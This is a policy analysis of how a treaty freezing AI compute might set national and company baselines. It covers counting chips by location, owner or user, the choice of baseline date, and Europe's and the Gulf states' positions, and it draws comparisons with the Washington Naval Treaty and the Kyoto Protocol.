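The most valuable concession would probably be a baseline that includes projects already under construction, with a deadline for finishing them. Counting the UAE's two nearly finished sites would add less than 1 percent to the world's compute. Counting the full 5 gigawatts would add about 10 million H100e, a fifth of today's total, and other countries would surely demand the same for their own plans.

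Both governments would also want a guarantee that the United States would license replacement chips. The war makes this more urgent because an Iranian attack could destroy a data center overnight, and a treaty that let owners replace worn-out chips but not destroyed ones would make that loss permanent. Smaller, hardened sites would reduce the risk but give inspectors more places to visit.

The Gulf states might object less to limits on training than to limits on chips. G42's chief executive has described AI services as a possible export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Selling those services takes a lot of inference, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow for existing models. OpenAI might want to train models in Abu Dhabi, but if a treaty prevented that, the UAE could still sell computing time.

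The two countries might negotiate separately, because a treaty that gave every compliant country equal access to chips would clearly benefit Saudi Arabia but end the UAE's lead over it. Neither could easily hold out if the United States and China had already agreed, because the United States could refuse to license the chips they need and Huawei has few to spare. But their investments give them some influence in Washington. The US government values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion.

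China might object to generous terms for the Gulf. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States should outscale China by building more compute with partners abroad, mainly Saudi Arabia and the UAE. If a treaty capped chips by location and gave the UAE room to grow, OpenAI could expand in Abu Dhabi after the United States had reached its own cap. China would probably insist on counting those chips toward the American total. The UAE could then still fill its data centers, but American companies would have to give up the same amount of compute elsewhere.

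## Europe and the American-owned data centers on its soil

Europe already has many more AI chips running than the Gulf states, but American companies operate most of them. If Europe hosts 5 percent of the world's AI compute, a figure people often use, a baseline that counts chips by location would give it about 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2026, while one that counts them by owner would probably give it 0.6 to 1.1 million.

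### Where the 5 percent figure comes from

The figure has no clear source, but it could come from either of two different data sets. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on GPU clusters, the United States and China together had about 90 percent of the world's compute. Epoch AI noted that Germany and France played only marginal roles. Europe could have had roughly half of the remaining 10 percent, or about 5 percent of the world's compute by location.

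The other candidate is a census of cloud data centers by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), researchers linked to the Oxford Internet Institute. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, American companies operated 87 of the AI sites in the census, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. European companies therefore operated 4.5 percent of these sites. Treating that figure as the share located in Europe would wrongly imply that Europe owns all the compute it hosts.

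Newer evidence is also consistent with about 5 percent of world AI compute being located in Europe. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together seemed to have less compute than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. That site now has about 818,000 H100e and probably had fewer then. Epoch AI's database of large sites covers about 46 percent of world compute. If Europe's major sites hold a similar share of its compute, Europe had at most 1.8 million H100e, or about 5 percent of a world stock of perhaps 35 million in mid-2026. The true share could be higher, because Europe may have more of its chips in small or unreported sites.

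The European Union's share must be smaller than Europe's, since the United Kingdom and Norway aren't members. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) compares countries by the power capacity of data centers built for AI. If companies carry out their published plans, the UK will have 1.4 gigawatts by 2030, or 3 percent of the world total. That would rank it third, so neither Norway nor any single EU country would reach 3 percent. China's share in this count is only 5 percent, which suggests that the count misses a lot of unannounced capacity. The count is more useful for comparing European countries with each other than for measuring their shares of the world total. If a treaty gave the EU a single baseline, the UK and Norway would have to negotiate their own.

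### Who operates the chips in Europe

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish three kinds of control a country can have over compute: data centers are on its territory, domestic companies own them, and domestic companies supply the chips. They checked nine cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 27 of the 132 AI sites were in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China.

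The EU had slightly more sites on its territory than the United States. But the census gives a site with a few hundred chips the same weight as a campus with hundreds of thousands, so it is a poor measure of how much compute each country has. It is a better guide to who operates the sites. Even if all six European-operated sites were in the EU, they would be only 22 percent of the EU's 27. Europe does worst on chip supply, because most of the chips came from Nvidia and the main alternatives were the American and Chinese cloud companies' own designs.

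The census probably understates European ownership. Its only European providers were Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, so it left out public supercomputers and specialist AI cloud companies such as Nebius and Nscale. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and weights each by its investment value, as a rough proxy for compute. American companies operated 56 percent of AI projects by value, but the researchers couldn't identify the operators of another 25 percent. Without those projects, the American share would be 75 percent, close to the 78 percent that the census implies for the EU.

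These data end in 2024 and cover many countries outside Europe, and the company that operates a data center doesn't always own the chips in it. The table is therefore only a rough guide to who owns the 2.5 million H100e that Europe would have at 5 percent of a world stock of 50 million:

| Owner | If American companies have 56% | If American companies have 75% |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | 1,400,000 | 1,875,000 |
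| EU AI factories | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| British public computers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| European and other private owners | 970,000 | 495,000 |
| All chips in Europe | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 |

Europe has 5 percent of world compute when chips are counted by location. Counted by owner, its share would fall to 2.2 percent in the first case and 1.25 percent in the second. The United States would gain the chips that Europe lost, but they would add only 3 or 4 percentage points to its share, which is already more than 70 percent.

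The AI factories are public supercomputing centers that offer computing time and technical help, mainly to researchers and small companies. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys Europe's shared supercomputers, oversees 19 AI factories in 16 countries. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the total investment in them at €2.6 billion. If all of that went to hardware, it would buy about 120,000 H100e at Epoch AI's estimate of equipment costs. The most powerful AI factory has 25,000 processors, according to Agence Europe. Even if all 19 were that large, they would have 475,000 processors in total.

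Britain's public computing capacity is smaller still. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) within a year. At 8-bit precision, 21 exaFLOPS equals roughly 10,600 H100e. The main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

European companies' chips are harder to count from public sources. The French developer Mistral has one of the largest AI data centers in the EU, at its Paris campus, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). Nebius and London-based Nscale rent out chips much as CoreWeave does. Some European-owned chips are outside Europe. Epoch AI's 2025 data include a 300-megawatt Nebius data center planned for New Jersey, with an estimated 380,000 H100e. Counting by owner would add those chips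 to Europe's total and could raise it by more than a third.

Counting chips by user could help Europe more, because the count would credit Europe with chips that European companies rent from American ones. It would also make Google DeepMind hard to assign to a country, because its headquarters are in London but its parent company is American. DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the treaty credited that compute to Britain, British compute would exceed the EU's entire public capacity many times over. The United States would surely insist on crediting it to the parent company.

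### Two governments with a claim to the same data center

Richardson and colleagues point out that a host country shares its authority over a data center with the operator's home country, which can claim authority over its companies wherever they work. The United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data stored abroad. An American company operating a data center in Frankfurt would therefore have to answer to Germany, the EU and the United States, which might want different things from it.

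The United States could use American data center operators to enforce rules on chips that have already left the country. For example, it could require Microsoft to keep records of who uses its chips in Europe, or to stop serving a particular customer. If the treaty gave the right to replace worn-out chips to their owner, Europe's share of chips by location could shrink over time, because European governments couldn't easily make an American company put the replacements in Europe.

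### The planned gigafactories

The EU's main answer to this dependence is a plan for up to seven AI gigafactories. These would be privately led data centers much larger than the AI factories, and the EU and national governments would support them by buying computing time. The June 2026 plans set these minimum sizes:

| | Medium sites | Large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 3 | 7 |
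| H100e per site at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 in total |
| H100e per site at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 in total |
| EU money per site for opening | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion in total |
| EU money per site for expansion | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion in total |

The details in the EuroHPC presentation were preliminary, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the same full sizes from the final call. If the final rules keep the H100e as the unit, each site would need only about 40,000 B300s, rather than the 100,000 "cutting-edge chips" that press reports often describe. At their minimum full size, all seven sites together would have less than half the compute that Colossus 2 in Tennessee has now.

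National governments must match the EU's money, which brings the public total to €10 billion. The European Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Open Future notes that only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, because the money for expansion depends on the EU budget that begins in 2028. The Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The firm public money, including the national contributions, would cover only about 6 percent of the cost of all seven.

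As of early December 2026, the EU hadn't selected any AI gigafactory sites. Companies had shown early interest, submitting 76 proposals for 60 sites by June 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. The formal call opened in July 2026 with a deadline of November 12. In October the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then extended the deadline for medium sites to February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets, but kept the December deadline for large ones.

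At least one group has announced a bid for an AI gigafactory. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Nscale, Telia, Verda and Skeleton want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Under the June plans, at least one site in a bid like this must reach 75,000 H100e. With separate national baselines, the chips would be counted under four countries instead of together under a single EU baseline.

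### Whether a 2026 or 2027 baseline would include them

A baseline set in 2026 would include no gigafactories, and one set in 2027 almost certainly wouldn't either. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), selection is expected in early 2027, and operations should start within 18 months. If the winners sign contracts in spring 2027, they would have until autumn 2028 to open. A consortium with a finished building might be faster, but it would have to install tens of thousands of H100e in about nine months for them to count toward a baseline set at the end of 2027. Expanding to full size could take another year.

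The AI factories have a better chance of opening in time. Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first seven, and EuroHPC JU (2025) also planned to deploy the last six in 2026. A 2027 treaty date would give the late ones time to open.

If the treaty also counted chips on order as of a date late in 2027, it could include the 220,000 H100e that the gigafactories must have at opening. The other 380,000 would be harder to claim without secured funding. Even all 600,000 would be less than half a percent of the 132 million H100e the world might have by the end of 2027. The gigafactories would therefore make little difference to the share of chips located in Europe, but they could nearly double the lower estimate of the chips Europe owns.

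Private projects could add more compute. Epoch AI's 2025 data include four planned French sites with a total of about 2.4 million H100e, all due in 2028. The largest, a 1-gigawatt campus for Mistral, would have both French and Emirati investors, so part of it might count toward the UAE's total if compute is counted by owner. These were rough estimates of announced plans, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt project to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier. Still, if even half of that compute arrives on time, a baseline at the end of 2028 would help Europe more than any rule that counts gigafactories early.

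The gigafactories also wouldn't be fully independent of the United States. The June plans let large American cloud companies become major customers and keep control of the capacity they use, which would count as American if chips were counted by user. EAIF (2026), which represents European AI companies, argues that publicly funded compute should go first to European users rather than to the companies whose dominance the plan is meant to reduce. Investors may prefer the American customers, because a long contract with Microsoft would make a site much easier to finance.

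The chips will mostly be American as well. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Operators that buy American chips must follow any American restrictions on their use. Under a treaty, Europe could own a gigafactory and have the right to replace its chips, but still need the US government's permission to replace them.

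### What Europe would lose and gain from a freeze

A freeze would probably keep Europe dependent on American cloud companies. In a June 2026 report, the Commission listed the EU's five largest cloud providers, all of them American, and warned that relying on them puts European data and services at risk. Without a limit, European companies could at least try to build their own capacity, but under a freeze they would have to buy chips or rights from existing owners, most of whom are American.

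Europe would also pay more for compute. If a limit raised rents by a dollar an hour, as in the earlier example of a cloud company, European customers would pay an extra $7 billion a year for every million H100e they rented. If they rented all 1.4 million H100e in the lower estimate of American holdings in Europe, they would pay about $10 billion more a year, nearly all of it profit for American companies. European governments could tax some of that profit, but only if the treaty or their tax laws kept the companies from booking it elsewhere.

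The case for a freeze is that Europe may fall further behind without one. In the earlier example of a freeze, the world's stock would otherwise have grown from 50 million to 250 million H100e by 2030. With the 3 to 5 percent share that Europe 2031 forecasts for Europe, the results would be:

| | Europe | United States | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the end of 2026 | 2.5 million | 37.5 million | 35 million | 15 to 1 |
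| No limit, Europe keeps 5% | 12.5 million | 175 million | 162.5 million | 14 to 1 |
| No limit, Europe falls to 3% | 7.5 million | 175 million | 167.5 million | 23 to 1 |

Without a limit, the gap would grow more than fourfold even if Europe kept its share. That would matter most if the best models needed ever larger clusters, because Europe would be less and less able to train them. But Europe would have three to five times as much compute as under a freeze. For hospitals and factories that only need computing time, that increase would matter more than the gap.

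Europe has some reason to expect its share to fall. McNeil reports that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. Slow construction is probably the bigger obstacle. Germany came last in the Carnegie study's ranking largely because its projects take so long. A freeze would make these handicaps matter less, since nobody would be building much, but it would also stop Europe from benefiting if it fixed them.

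### What ASML gives Europe to bargain with

Europe has more influence over future chips than its share of current ones suggests. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's processors. Under American pressure, the Dutch government doesn't license their sale to China.

If the Netherlands stopped exports to everyone, existing factories could keep running for a time with the machines they have, but they would find it hard to expand and would eventually need ASML's parts and engineers. Dutch cooperation would also help a treaty that limits chip production, since ASML knows where its machines are and inspectors could track new ones from a single supplier.

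Carrying out the threat would also hurt Europe, which gets its own AI chips from the same factories and would lose its supply along with everyone else. The United States could retaliate, because ASML makes the light source, a key part of its machines, in California. The Dutch government also has the main say over export licenses, and it might not want to risk the country's most valuable company for a French or Polish data center.

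Using the threat could also weaken it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that a country may be able to use this kind of leverage only once before others find different suppliers. Replacing ASML would take many years, but a cutoff would give the United States, Japan and China much more reason to develop alternatives.

A freeze would reduce ASML's importance. If 50 million H100e last five years on average, the world would need to replace 10 million a year, less than a third of the roughly 33 million it is adding in 2026. Chipmakers could probably meet that demand with the machines they already own, and ASML would lose some sales. Europe would therefore do best to bargain before the limit starts. It could ask the other parties for credit for the gigafactories, which at full size would amount to about 1 percent of today's world stock, or for a guarantee that the United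 States will license replacement chips.

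## How the counting rule and the baseline date change who gains

The United States has the most AI compute under every counting rule, and China has the second most. The counting rule can decide whether smaller holders get a baseline at all. The baseline date may matter even more for holders that are still building.

### Countries under each rule

The table gives shares of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, except where a cell gives another date.

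| Holder | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68–72% | At least 79% | About 82% (end of 2026) |
| China | About 9% (6–15%) | 5–9% | About 14% (9–24%) |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Under 0.5% (end of 2026) | Under 0.5% (end of 2026) | Unknown, probably near zero |
| Europe | About 5% (mid-2026) | 1.3–2.2% (end of 2026) | Unknown |
| Rest of the world | 13–18% | Up to 15%, owners mostly unidentified | Unknown |

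The American share by location at the end of 2025 is a range because the best source may also count the first half of 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report a share of 72 percent for all compute added since 2022. The United States took 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), which draws on the same Epoch AI data. If the world added about 15 million H100e in those six months, the American share at the end of 2025 was closer to 68 percent.

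When chips are counted by owner, China's share depends on which chips are included. Epoch AI's estimate of just over 5 percent leaves out smuggled chips and those from Chinese makers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk's figures include both and come to 9 percent.

Counting chips by user instead of by location would benefit the United States and China at the expense of other countries. Based on Pilz and Khan's projections for the end of 2026 and a rough world total of 50 million H100e, the US share would rise from 74 percent to 82 percent, and China's from 7 percent to 10 percent. The combined share of all other countries would fall from 19 percent to 8 percent, because American and Chinese companies use many chips located in countries such as Malaysia.

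The United States and China would therefore share an interest in this rule if they wrote the treaty together. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join. But a country that had lost credit for its data centers might not think this access makes up for the loss.

The two governments would disagree about counting by owner, which would put the American lead between 9 to 1 and 16 to 1, compared with 7 or 8 to 1 by location. China would do best if the treaty counted chips and ignored their speed. It has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the compute, because many of its chips are slow.

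Europe would want chips counted by location, and so would the UAE if American investors bought G42. Some countries would get little under any counting rule. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI data center operating in Australia or South Korea in June 2026.

### Companies under each rule

The order of the companies changes much more. The figures below are in H100e and refer to the end of 2025.

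| Company | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5,000,000 | At least 1,583,000 |
| Microsoft | 3,500,000 | Unknown |
| Amazon | 2,500,000 | Unknown |
| Meta | 2,250,000 | At least 996,000 |
| Oracle | 1,000,000 | Unknown, probably small |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | Probably near zero |
| SpaceXAI | 550,000 | 615,000 |
| OpenAI | Near zero | 1,743,000 |
| Anthropic | Near zero | 1,190,000 |

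Google's and Meta's figures by user are minimums because Epoch AI counts only their leading AI labs. Google would do well under either counting rule, since DeepMind alone used almost as much compute as OpenAI. CoreWeave and Oracle would lose most of their baselines in a count by user, because renting out chips is their main AI business. SpaceXAI's figures under the two rules were close in 2025, but it has since begun renting chips to its rivals.

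The owner column also mostly counts chips sold, while the user column counts chips available to work. About 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 may not have been running yet. Epoch AI says chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, so some of these chips may not have reached their owners. If a treaty credited chips only to users, negotiators would have to decide who gets credit for those 4 million, which is more than twice what China had at home.

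### What a year's delay does

If the stock of chips grows by a factor of g in a year, a fraction 1 − 1/g of the chips at the end of that year is less than a year old. Suppose the stock grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, the rate Epoch AI first estimated for chip sales since 2022. Setting the baseline 12 months later would then make it 3.3 times as large, and about 70 percent of it would be chips bought in that year. Growth is now slower, and with the factor of 2.6 that Li found for the latest year, new chips would make up 62 percent.

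A delay raises nearly every holder's amount but doesn't raise every holder's share:

| Holder and counting rule | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by location | 68–72% (end of 2025) | About 74% (end of 2026) |
| Five largest American owners | 63% (early 2024) | 71% (end of 2025) |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, by user | 15% (end of 2025) | 23% (end of 2026) |
| UAE, by location | 0.05% (end of 2026) | 1.6% (early 2028) |
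| China, by location | 9% (end of 2025) | 7% (end of 2026) |

The five owners' gain is calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data. The other later shares are projections, and the UAE's is the least certain because of the war. China is the only holder in the table that clearly loses from waiting, unless it can buy far more foreign chips in the meantime.

Moving the baseline date by one year can make a large difference to a company growing as fast as OpenAI. It used the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, compared with 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

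Moving the baseline date by even a few months can change who gains. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in one quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Together, they had more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates all the chips in China had at the end of 2025. The exact date can matter even more when a new chip is released. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has begun shipping its Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by July 2026. A company that had waited for Rubin chips would lose out if the baseline date fell just before they were delivered.

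### The rush before an announced date

Suppose governments announce that they will count everyone's chips in 12 months. A company would get a right to compute for each chip it has installed by then, but none for chips it installs later. In the earlier example of a cloud company, scarcity added about $7,000 a year to the income from each H100. At that rate, a right lasting five years would be worth $35,000 before discounting. Epoch AI lists an H100 at $25,000, so a company could profit from buying one for the right alone.

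Companies would also keep old chips they would otherwise scrap. If the treaty counted chips delivered but not running, companies might leave some of them in warehouses permanently.

The rush would cost some companies far less than others. Dividing the prices in Epoch AI's sales data by each chip's speed gives the cost of adding one H100e to a baseline:

| Chip | Main buyer | Price per chip | Price per H100e |
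|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | Google | $4,059 | $4,400 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | $4,000 | $5,900 |
| MI300X | Meta, Microsoft | $12,500 | $9,500 |
| H100 | Many companies | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Chinese companies | $20,000 | $25,900 |

These estimates are for chips on sale in 2024 and exclude servers and power. Newer chips offer more speed for the money. The prices may not fully reflect what Google and Amazon pay to design their own chips, but that cost is largely fixed, so each additional chip is still cheap. Google could add almost six H100e for the price of one in a Chinese data center.

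Chip factories couldn't expand much in a year, so a rush to buy before the baseline date would mostly raise prices and change who got the chips. Nvidia would profit, and companies that had already placed large orders would do better than new customers. The US government could influence who got chips by granting or refusing export licenses. China would have more reason to smuggle chips, since each one might bring a lasting right to replace it.

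Counting only running chips would discourage hoarding, but it would reward holders that already had buildings and power. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took weeks. Building a new site takes much longer. The typical time in the Carnegie study is 24 months in the United States, so a developer there could just finish a site with two years' notice. A German developer would need another year and a half.

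The delay would also weaken the treaty. The world's stock of compute is growing so fast that a freeze announced a year ahead would permit more than twice as much compute as an immediate one, even if nobody rushed to buy chips before it took effect.

### A date in the past

Governments could prevent a rush to install chips before the baseline date by choosing a date that has already passed when they announce it. But holders that have added chips since that date would have more than the baseline allows.

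The treaty could soften this by using the past date only to set shares, and applying those shares to a later total. Suppose it takes each holder's share at the end of 2025 and sets a world ceiling of 50 million H100e at the end of 2026:

| Holder and counting rule | Share, end of 2025 | Credited amount | Expected holding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by location | 72% | 36 million | 37 million | −1 million |
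| China, by location | 10% | 5 million | 3.4 million | +1.6 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, by user | 14.7% | 7.3 million | 11.7 million | −4.4 million |
| UAE, by location | 0.04% | 0.02 million | 0.4 million | −0.4 million |

The UAE's expected holding includes the chips for its nearly finished sites, but it would be allowed to fill only about a twentieth of that capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up more than a third of their compute, and might reasonably object that they had broken no rule by growing. China would be allowed to add 1.6 million H100e, almost half of what it already has.

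A reserve for late builders would reduce the unfairness. From 2013, the European Union's carbon market set aside 5 percent of its permits for new entrants. Five percent of 50 million H100e is 2.5 million, which would cover the UAE's nearly finished sites, Humain's current plans and all seven European gigafactories at their minimum full size. The other holders would each get about 5 percent less.

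An older baseline date also makes it harder to check what countries and companies declare. Companies have invoices, but inspectors can't see what a data center held two years ago, and Epoch AI is less certain about who bought Nvidia's chips before 2024. Customs records can help. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, including its share of the server, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H100s. Such a gap can show that a declaration is incomplete, but not where the chips are now.

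### The Washington Naval Conference

The major naval powers faced a similar problem after the First World War. On November 12, 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan immediately stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). He wanted to set the future ratio of their fleets by their existing strength. He had kept the details secret so that no navy could rush to finish ships before the count.

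| Capital ships | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnage to keep at first under Hughes's plan | 500,650 | 604,450 | 299,700 |
| Long-term limit in Hughes's plan | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Limit in the treaty of February 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Final ratio | 5 | 5 | 3 |

France and Italy each got 175,000 tons. The limits rose by 5 percent partly because of a dispute over one battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it among the unfinished ships to be scrapped, but Japan insisted that it was already in service and eventually kept it. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

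The powers also disagreed about the rest of the ships under construction. The United States had spent more than $330 million on its 15. American naval experts counted unfinished ships by how much of the work was done, which supported a Japanese limit of 60 percent of the American one. Japan wanted 70 percent and argued that only finished ships should count.

A chip treaty could use the American method for data centers. By Epoch AI's estimates, a building with power but no chips accounts for about 32 percent of a data center's full cost, so the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi would count for about 80,000 H100e instead of 253,000. The United States would gain most, as it did in 1921, because it has the most under construction.

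The comparison with battleships fails in several ways. A battleship could serve for 20 years, so the right to keep existing ships was long-lasting, while most of today's chips will wear out by the early 2030s. Navies owned the ships they used, so nobody had to decide whether to count a ship toward its owner's total or its user's. There were only a few dozen ships to count, all known by name.

Britain had the largest fleet before the Washington Naval Treaty but accepted equality with the United States, which could afford to outbuild it, so the treaty's ratios didn't simply preserve existing strength. In return, the United States gave up future growth. It would have less to gain from a chip treaty because it already has the largest stock of chips and is building the most.

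Japan accepted the lower ratio after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Many Japanese naval officers still resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later. China would probably ask for concessions too, such as an end to export controls, since grandfathering would leave it with about a tenth of the American amount, compared with the three fifths Japan accepted.

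### Russia and Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows what can happen when a baseline date is too old. For 2008 to 2012, it limited most industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions to a percentage of their 1990 levels. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much as they had in 1990, even though their industries had since collapsed along with the Soviet Union.

| Tons of carbon dioxide or equivalent | Russia | Ukraine |
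|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | 3.3 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Yearly average, 2008–2012 | About 2.2 billion | About 0.4 billion |
| Surplus over the five years | 5–6 billion | About 2.5 billion |

Both countries could sell the surplus to governments that were over their own limits. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because a buyer could meet its target without anyone cutting emissions. Many governments refused to buy, and most of the surplus went unused, though Japan bought rights to emit 30 million tons from Ukraine in 2009.

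Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol knew in 1997 that Russian emissions had already fallen by about a third, so they knowingly gave Russia a surplus of emission allowances. The surplus helped secure Russia's consent, which became essential after the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Several eastern European countries chose baselines earlier than 1990. Hungary used its average for 1985 to 1987, and Poland used 1988.

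Chip stocks are growing almost everywhere, so an old baseline date would leave most holders over their limits. A holder could still have a surplus if the treaty applied old shares to a larger total. China's extra 1.6 million H100e in the earlier example is such a surplus, and it might help secure China's consent, as Russia's surplus helped secure Russia's. But China would need more chips to use the surplus, and Huawei's expected output for 2026 is little more than half that amount.

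Counting compute by user could also give China a surplus much like Russia's. With a baseline date at the end of 2026, China would get credit for about 1.7 million H100e that its companies rent abroad. The American rule on remote access could end many of those rentals in February 2027, leaving China with rights to compute it no longer used. If the treaty allowed sales of these rights, American companies might pay Chinese ones for permission to run the same chips.

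### An equal ceiling for the United States and China

The two countries could instead agree on the same ceiling, whatever each had before. Pilz and Khan's figures for the end of 2026 imply 37 million H100e in the United States and 3.4 million in China, or 40.4 million together. The table compares three possible ceilings with halving each country's total.

| Rule | American limit | Chinese limit | United States must remove | China may add |
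|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut by half | 18.5 million | 1.7 million | 18.5 million | None; must remove 1.7 million |
| Equal, at China's level | 3.4 million | 3.4 million | 33.6 million | None |
| Equal, same total as now | 20.2 million | 20.2 million | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Equal, at the American level | 37 million | 37 million | None | 33.6 million |

A ceiling set at China's level would leave the United States with less compute than its five largest data centers have today. A ceiling set at the American level would change little at first, and it would let China increase its compute elevenfold if it could get the chips.

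The middle ceiling would be less drastic for the United States than it looks. If a fifth of today's chips wear out each year, American owners could get down to 20.2 million in a little over two years just by not replacing them. If Huawei kept making 880,000 H100e a year and its chips lasted five years, China would never have more than 4.4 million of them at a time. Unless China imported chips or expanded production a great deal, the United States would keep a lead of about 4.6 to 1, even though the limit was formally the same for both.

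An equal ceiling would remove countries' incentive to rush to buy chips, because buying early wouldn't raise their limits. It would also end the dispute over the baseline date, and China would have less reason to exaggerate its holdings. But each country would still have to divide its limit among its companies, and American companies might rush to secure a share.

The counting rule would still matter for enforcement. If the ceiling applied only to chips on each country's territory, American companies could move 16.8 million H100e to Canada or Malaysia and keep using them. If chips were counted by user, those chips would still count toward the American total. The United States would then have about 41 million H100e and the other treaty country about 5.1 million. Dividing the total equally would allow each 23 million, so the United States would have to give up 18 million, only slightly more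 than under a count by location.

American negotiators might also worry that China could pool its chips for one project while the United States might not, an objection Parrack considers. OpenAI should have about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, twice as much as all of China has at home. If China ever reached a ceiling of 20.2 million and pooled it, a Chinese project could have almost three times as much as OpenAI.

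A fixed but unequal ratio would be a compromise. The naval ratio of 5 to 3 would give the United States 25.3 million of the same 40.4 million H100e and China 15.2 million. That is more than four times what China has now, but Japan eventually rejected its share under the same ratio as too low.
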